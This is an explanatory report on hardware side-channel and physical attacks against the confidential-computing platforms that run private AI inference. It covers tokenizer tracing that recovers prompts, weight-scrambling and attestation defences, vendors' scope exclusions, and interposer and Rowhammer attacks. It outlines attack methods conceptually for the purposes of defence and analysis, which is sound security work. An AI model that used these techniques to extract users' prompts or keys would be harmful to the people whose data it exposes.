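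Coarser timers and random noise mostly slow down an attacker, who can average repeated measurements, as in the attacks on AMD's scheduler. Ten times as much noise requires about 100 times as many measurements. This is a serious obstacle if the victim processes a secret only once, as a service usually does with a prompt, but less of one if the secret is a key that the server uses thousands of times a day. Coarser timers have little effect on a malicious host, which controls its own clocks and can use signals that need no timer, such as page faults and TSX-Probe.

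Noise can also come from extra work. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the program that finds common entries in users' reports, which ran an extra step for each new entry. They added a random number of dummy entries, so that an observer who counted the steps could not tell whether the last user had added a new one. The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. If an attacker has to choose between two equally likely inputs, the normalised advantage is at most

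(*e*^ε − 1) / 2 + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 0.053, which means the attacker guesses correctly at most 52.6% of the time. This takes about 200 dummy entries on average, a small addition for a service that processes 10,000 or more reports.

The defence worked in the part of the program the researchers designed it for. In an earlier part, an attacker who counted how often the program used each page did better than the supposed limit. The calculation of that limit covered only the total number of steps, so the page counts gave the attacker a signal with no added noise.

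On shared GPUs, customers can similarly mask their kernel launches with extra memory barriers.

A guest could also try to detect an attack. Hornetz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a monitor inside the confidential VM that raises an alarm when page faults and cache misses exceed normal levels. The best chance of detection may be during the six hours the attacker spent mapping the vocabulary, when inference ran about ten times slower than normal. After that, the attacker can steal a prompt from a single tokenization, so an alarm could come too late.

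### CloakLM scrambles the weights in GPU memory

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker copies model weights directly from GPU memory or records them as they cross the PCIe bus. Model servers usually store weights in large continuous blocks and load the layers in order, so an attacker with a raw copy can use that regular layout to reconstruct the model.

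CloakLM is a working prototype that adds about 300 lines of code to vLLM and PyTorch. It loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their 2-megabyte pages across the GPU's memory. The GPU's page tables keep track of the pages, so the model runs as usual. CloakLM also sends meaningless traffic over the PCIe bus to slow down anyone copying the GPU's memory over that bus.

The researchers tested the defence with a simple reconstruction attack that tried different orders of the memory blocks until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, this reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of weights in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it failed within the same time on only 64 megabytes. That amount fills 32 pages, which have

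32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

possible orders.

The scrambling had no measurable effect on the speed of individual inference steps. Rearranging the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and doing so every 1,500 steps caused no noticeable drop in overall performance. The extra PCIe traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, but increased the estimated time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

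CloakLM does not encrypt the weights, so each stolen page still contains 2 megabytes of readable numbers. A more sophisticated attacker might work out the order of the pages without trying every possibility. If the model is a modified version of a public one, for example, comparing each page with the original could reveal where it belongs.

Jain and colleagues also assume that the host is trustworthy and exclude timing attacks. CloakLM could therefore supplement GPU-CC against someone who taps the hardware, but it cannot replace GPU-CC or stop the host and co-tenant side channels described here.

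### How a platform regains trust after a flaw

A microcode fix protects a client only if the client can tell which servers have it. A malicious operator might leave the old version running and claim to have installed the fix. AMD prevents this by tying the key that signs attestation reports to the version of the chip's firmware and microcode.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the chip derives this signing key from its own secrets and a set of version numbers. A chip can calculate keys for its current version and older ones, but not newer ones, so an unpatched server cannot sign a report as a patched one. The microcode number is the lowest on any core, so it drops if the host leaves even one core unpatched.

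Trust returns in four steps:

1. The manufacturer releases microcode or firmware with a higher version number.
2. The operator installs it. At first, new firmware can run provisionally, so the operator can return to the old version if something goes wrong. During this time, reports cannot use a key for the new version.
3. The operator commits to the new firmware. The chip can now sign with the new key, although the operator may keep reporting the old version until customers have the new certificates.
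4. Clients raise the minimum version they accept and refuse servers below it.

Provisional firmware cannot use the new key, because the host could otherwise obtain a report for the new version and then roll back to the vulnerable one.

AMD took more than seven months to release the *StackWarp* fix and publish the attestation values that clients need to check for it. Its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists microcode released on 14 July 2025, but the alternative platform firmware for fourth-generation EPYC chips came out only on 15 December. AMD added the minimum attestation values to the bulletin on 27 February 2026, six weeks after the attack became public on 15 January. For the standard fourth-generation chips (Genoa), a client should require a microcode value of at least 0x56. Other models have different minimums, so the client also needs to identify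 the chip model.

Some flaws threaten attestation itself. According to the server maker MiTAC Computing, Google's researchers found one that could let an attacker load malicious microcode. The version number reported by such a machine would be unreliable. AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode. For third- and fourth-generation EPYC chips, it also released new SEV firmware, which lets a confidential VM verify the fix through its attestation report.

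Intel also renews attestation after serious flaws, as it did when it replaced SGX's keys after Foreshadow. Updating a server cannot recover data that has already leaked, so customers also have to replace any passwords or keys an attacker might have copied. Clients that refuse old versions may have fewer servers available until operators update them.

### Hardware changes that exist only as proposals

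Microcode updates cannot easily remove leaks that come from a processor's basic design. Hornetz and colleagues propose several changes to TDX but have not built or tested them, since most would require new Intel hardware.

The first defence would add the encryption key's identifier to the tags that caches use to identify their lines. A read by the host would then no longer remove the VM's copy of a line, which would stop Load+Probe and TSX-Probe. Alternatively, the processor could make every such read fail or behave as a cache miss. Neither change would stop Prime+Probe, because the host's and VM's lines would still compete for the limited places in each cache set.

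Hornetz and colleagues also propose memory pages that the host cannot block while the VM exists. If a VM kept its tokenizer's vocabulary on such pages, SEPTrace would no longer reveal when the VM accessed them. The host could not move these pages to disk or to another machine while the VM was running, but many confidential VMs do not need those functions, so this seems a reasonable trade-off. A setting that disables the block and unblock calls for the whole VM would be simpler, but TDX does not currently offer one.

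The table compares the main defences. The costs come from different machines and workloads, so they are not directly comparable.

| Attack class | Defence | Works against a malicious host? | Cost | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | Barriers or safe array positions in the victim's code | Yes | Small if the code needs few of them | Any vulnerable code that developers missed |
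| Spectre variant 2 | Predictor isolation and flushes | Only if the processor, trusted firmware or guest enforces them | Up to 2.7% for the Branch Privilege Injection fix | Attacks in which the victim trains its own predictor |
| Load Value Injection | Barriers after vulnerable loads | Yes | Enclave code 2 to 19 times slower | Ordinary side channels |
| Other data sampling attacks | Microcode, buffer clearing and new chips | Yes, if the hardware enforces the fix and the client checks the version | Up to 50% for some programs after Downfall | Buffers that nobody has tested |
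| Attacks from the second SMT thread | SMT off, or AMD's SMT Protection | Yes, if attestation confirms it | Work the second thread could have done | Shared caches, page faults, attacks between turns |
| Contention with co-tenants | A whole machine or GPU for one customer | No | Unused capacity | Everything the host can observe |
| Page and cache tracing of the tokenizer | Data-oblivious lookups | Yes | About 1–10 ms per 1,000 lookups | Text length, other CPU code, ciphertext on some AMD machines |
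| Counter and ciphertext attacks on SEV-SNP | Zen 5 options | Yes, where the platform supports them | Newer chips and host software | Page faults and cache use |
| Timing and activity patterns | Noise or dummy work | Partly | Extra computation; about 200 dummy entries in SNPeek's example | Repeated measurements and signals without added noise |
| Copying weights from GPU memory | CloakLM, a prototype | No | About 1.1 s of extra loading time per gigabyte | Readable contents of each page |
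| TDX page blocking and exact cache-line tests | Protected pages and new cache tags, proposals only | Yes, if Intel builds them | New hardware and less flexible memory management | Prime+Probe |

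## Are side channels the chip maker's problem, and how serious are they in practice?

Intel and AMD accept responsibility for some leaks. They released fixes when researchers showed that a processor could transiently pass protected data to an attacker, as in Foreshadow and SKYFALL. Other side channels reveal only a VM's activity, such as which memory it uses. The companies exclude many of these from their TEEs' security guarantees and ask developers to write code that does not leak through them. TDXRay used excluded side channels of this kind to recover prompts from a tokenizer. For AI services, the dispute is therefore about who should protect users' prompts.

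### What Intel and AMD exclude

In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treats the hypervisor, the BIOS and all other VMs as "fully untrusted", meaning they may be malicious and work together. But it says side-channel attacks on the CPU's internal structures are "not specifically prevented by any hardware means", and that sensitive code, such as a cryptographic library, "should be written in a way which helps prevent such attacks". AMD also excludes from its threat model attempts to identify a VM's software from its access patterns, and attacks on the memory bus while the VM is running.

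AMD still applies these exclusions. In its May 2026 bulletin on Hornetz and colleagues' TDXRay, it described the techniques as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope" and saw no new vulnerability in its own products. Intel replied to the researchers in April that the attack relied on "architecturally permitted observation of shared microarchitectural resources". In other words, Intel considers the processor to be working as specified. It added that software inside the TEE could prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists side channels among the threats its platform does not cover.

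Good arguments support this position. Programs that share a cache affect each other's speed, and a processor that prevented this completely would lose much of the benefit of sharing. The developer also knows which data is secret, while the processor cannot distinguish a lookup that depends on a password from a harmless one. Cryptographic libraries show that careful code can close such leaks, at least when the code is small and specialists maintain it.

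### The researchers' objections

Researchers reply that customers buy a TEE to keep the host out, and that the host is best placed to use these signals. One of the researchers who attacked SEV through performance counters told SecurityWeek that attacks from an untrusted hypervisor are "exactly what technologies like AMD SEV or Intel TDX are trying to prevent".

Hornetz and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that the exclusions shift the burden to application developers, who lack general-purpose tools to measure leaks, let alone close them. The SNPeek results support this. Signal's oblivious RAM hides which record a program uses, but on an AMD server it still leaked information through repeated ciphertext. A developer can follow the standard advice and still miss a leak that exists on only one maker's chips.

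Tools are less scarce now that both research teams have published their code. But TDXRay runs in the host's operating-system kernel, so a customer who rents a confidential VM cannot use it there. They would need their own TDX server to test their software with it.

A tokenizer's access pattern reveals the text it processes, so AMD's argument that access patterns mostly reveal the program rather than its data also fails here.

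Security reviews may not cover every side channel. Google's review of TDX 1.5 acknowledged the risk of side-channel attacks but left leaks of a VM's memory-access patterns out of its scope. A good result in such a review is therefore not evidence that the host cannot trace a customer's software.

Chip makers have built defences against some of the attacks they exclude from their guarantees, so the exclusions don't mark the limit of what their hardware could do. In its response to Zhang and colleagues, AMD put all of SNPeek's techniques out of scope, then pointed to two features of its Zen 5 processors that address some of them. Intel's TDX includes a defence against single-stepping, and Intel repaired part of it after researchers broke it.

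### How AI services respond

TDXRay does not report how the AI companies replied after its researchers notified them in November 2025. Several operators have published designs that reduce the risk in other ways.

Meta is the most explicit. The October 2026 version of its white paper describes monitoring its hosts for new processes, kernel changes and remote logins, which could catch an employee who installs a tracing tool. This monitoring depends on Meta's own staff, so it protects users better from one dishonest employee than from the company as a whole. Meta also limits the detail and frequency of the performance measurements that leave the VM, and hides how much traffic goes to the models that classify users' input. If a flaw weakened its privacy guarantees and no fix was imminent, Meta says only that it would "evaluate disabling" the service.

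Apple, Google and Meta also try to stop attackers from singling out a user. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody can target particular users "without attempting a broad compromise of the entire PCC system". The security firm Trail of Bits observed in *PCC* (2024) that this also limits the damage from hardware leaks. Google hides users' network addresses with relays run by other companies, and uses anonymous tokens to separate users' identities from their requests.

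A simple calculation shows how much this helps. If an attacker controls *k* of *N* servers and each request goes to a random server, the chance that at least one of a user's *r* requests reaches a compromised server is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*r*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker controls one server out of 1,000 and the user sends 300 requests a month. The chance that at least one of those requests reaches the attacker's server is about 26%. The attacker cannot choose the user or know in advance when a request will arrive, although a prompt may contain its author's name. Random routing therefore protects one particular person well, but the attacker still sees about one in every 1,000 requests to the service. If the attacker controls every host (*k* = *N*), random routing does not help at all.

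The routing also has to be truly random. A malicious load balancer could otherwise drop a user's connections until one reached the compromised server. Meta therefore limits the number of retries and sets a minimum number of servers to choose from.

Google's white paper on Private AI Compute does not discuss side channels, but Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026) do in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. They expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, and write that data should stay protected even when a TEE fails. Their system collects usage statistics from phones. Each phone encrypts its data so that the server can add up the encrypted values and decrypt only the total, which means no individual's data is ever in the TEE's memory as plain text. This method works for sums but not for AI inference, because a language model has to process the words of a particular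 prompt.

Smaller providers describe the remaining risk in different ways. Tinfoil (2025), which sells private inference, points out that its machines run only its own code, never its users'. This is a strong defence against co-tenants, but it does not stop Tinfoil's own staff or an intruder who gains control of a host. Cohere's *Security Model* lists side channels, physical attacks and traffic patterns as remaining risks, but a customer who reads only Cohere's assurance that nobody else can see their data would not learn about them.

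Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research towards making users' trust "cryptographically guaranteed". Cryptography can ensure that only an attested server receives the key to a prompt, but the server's caches may still reveal the prompt once the software starts to process it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's longer report, *Confidential Inference Systems*, came out in June 2025, five months before the TDXRay researchers contacted Anthropic.

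### How one stolen key could have kept working

The harm from a side channel also depends on the rest of the service. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. One of these problems would have made a single successful leak far more valuable to an attacker (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

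The service's attestation reports originally contained no timestamp and no random number from the client, so an old report looked as good as a new one. An attacker could have exploited this as follows:

1. The attacker uses a side channel once to steal a genuine server's TLS key, the key with which the server proves its identity on an encrypted connection.
2. The attacker saves the attestation report that vouches for that key.
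3. The attacker sets up an ordinary server anywhere in the world and presents the saved report.
4. Any phone that connects accepts the report and sends its messages to the attacker.

Without the flaw, a stolen session key would typically expose only one connection. Meta fixed the flaw by including a random number from the client's handshake in every report.

Another finding concerned the response to known hardware flaws. The client relied on AMD's firmware to report its own version, so old firmware that an attacker had compromised could have reported a current version number. The client now checks the version in a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware cannot forge.

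Other problems gave insiders an easier route than any side channel. The VM loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software. Trail of Bits found that a malicious employee could have used one of these settings to make the VM load spying code without invalidating its attestation report. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It deliberately did not fix the other eight, which the auditors rated as low severity or informational.

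### From the laboratory to a working service

The attacks that recover prompts from a confidential VM require control of the host. Nearly everyone on the internet lacks that control, but the cloud operator's administrators have it, and so do intruders who have taken over the operator's machines. A TEE is supposed to protect against both groups.

Laboratory conditions make less difference to a malicious host than to a co-tenant, because the host can reduce noise in the same ways Hornetz and colleagues did. The host has less control over how many users a server handles at once. The TDXRay experiments do not show whether mixed requests from several users would defeat the attack or just require better software to sort them.

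It is also hard to find out whether anyone has used such attacks. In November 2026, the AMD scheduler flaws TSA-SQ, TSA-L1 and TSA-Fill were not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This is only weak evidence that nobody exploits them. Most traces of a host attack are on the host, where the attacker can delete them, and the customer might notice only a slight delay. The catalogue also covers only flaws with an official number, and behaviour that a chip maker considers out of scope may never get one.

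In November 2026, attackers broke into NEAR AI and Phala through software with no password and a server in developer mode. As long as such openings exist, an attacker has little reason to spend hours mapping a tokenizer's vocabulary for a side-channel attack. Side channels will matter more to services that have closed the easier routes.

### Other routes to the same data

A memory interposer is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. CyberInsider reports that researchers built TEE.fail, which records memory traffic, for under $1,000. They used it to extract an Intel attestation key, which lets an attacker produce valid attestation reports without a TEE. They also impersonated attested NVIDIA GPUs and read users' data from language-model applications. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, and the attack works even with AMD's ciphertext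 hiding turned on. That feature hides encrypted data from the host's software, but a probe on the memory bus can still record it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is cheaper and changes memory instead of reading it. The parts for each device cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The device drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor later decrypts old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, which let the host read its memory, and to forge an attestation report for a rogue VM. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software.

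These prices undermine one of AMD's reasons for excluding attacks on live memory. In 2020, AMD called these attacks "very complex" and wrote that they required significant resources. AMD still relies on the exclusion, which its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives as the reason for not fixing another physical attack.

**Start-up attacks.** Before SEV-SNP starts, the server's firmware sets up the connections between parts of the processor. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) used malicious firmware to misdirect the security processor's writes while it was preparing the Reverse Map Table, so the table failed to keep the hypervisor out of the VM's memory. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and firmware but no physical access, and it yields plaintext instead of a trace the attacker must interpret. *Mior* also corrupts SEV-SNP's protections at start-up. Unlike page tracing,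 these attacks depend on mistakes in AMD's checks, so AMD can fix them without redesigning its caches.

StackWarp could let a malicious host with SMT turned on change what a program in the VM did, rather than observe it. Zhang and colleagues used it to steal a key, bypass a password and gain administrator rights inside the VM. AMD has since fixed the flaw.

**Rowhammer on GPUs.** In GPUBreach, an ordinary GPU program repeatedly accesses memory cells until neighbouring bits flip, then uses the changed bits to take over the GPU's page tables. The University of Toronto reports that its researchers then exploited a driver flaw to take control of the whole computer, in under 20 seconds on an RTX A6000 workstation card. For an attacker who shares a vulnerable GPU, this is much more powerful than measuring a neighbour's kernel launches. GPUBreach does not show that the same attack works on a server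 GPU in confidential mode.

An attacker can eavesdrop on network traffic without access to the server. Encryption hides the contents of messages but not necessarily their size and timing. If a service sends each token separately without padding, message sizes may hint at word lengths. Hornetz and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Nasr, who found that response times could reveal limited information, such as the topic of a conversation.

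The cheapest route therefore depends on the access that an attacker already has:

| Attacker | Probably the cheapest route | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | Size and timing of messages | Length and sometimes topic |
| Outsider who can reach the service | An ordinary software bug, as at NEAR AI | Potentially everything in the VM |
| Customer on the same GPU | Timing, or Rowhammer on a vulnerable card | Model and reply length from timing; keys and other data from Rowhammer |
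| Administrator who controls the host's software | An unpatched flaw if there is one, otherwise page and cache tracing | Full access in the worst case; prompts from tracing |
| Technician who can open the server | An interposer | Attestation keys, or the VM's memory |

Side channels are most attractive to an attacker who controls the software on a host with up-to-date microcode and firmware but has no physical access to the machine. A remote administrator of a well-run cloud is in this position. A technician in the data centre may do better with a physical attack using a $159 board than with weeks of work on a cache attack.

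A forged attestation report can also come from a machine outside the operator's data centre. Meta responded by restricting which CPUs its clients trust and publishing the identities of authorised hosts, so an attacker who steals a key from another server cannot use it to pass that server off as one of Meta's.

### What would settle the argument?

Much of the disagreement depends on how much overhead it adds to fix a leak in software. For the tokenizer, data-oblivious lookups add little, which supports Intel's claim that software can fix the leak. Running TDXRay against a complete data-oblivious tokenizer would show whether the rest of the text-handling code still leaks.

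Other parts of an AI system are harder to protect this way. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model runs on the CPU and uses two of eight experts in each layer. Chip makers advise avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets, and the simplest way to do that here, hiding which experts the model chose, is to run all eight. That takes four times as much computation in those layers and eliminates the savings the design is meant to provide.

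Some platform changes, by contrast, might cost little. For example, Hornetz and colleagues propose an option that would stop the host from blocking a VM's pages. Only Intel can add that option, but the developers of an AI service can replace a leaky tokenizer without waiting for a new processor.
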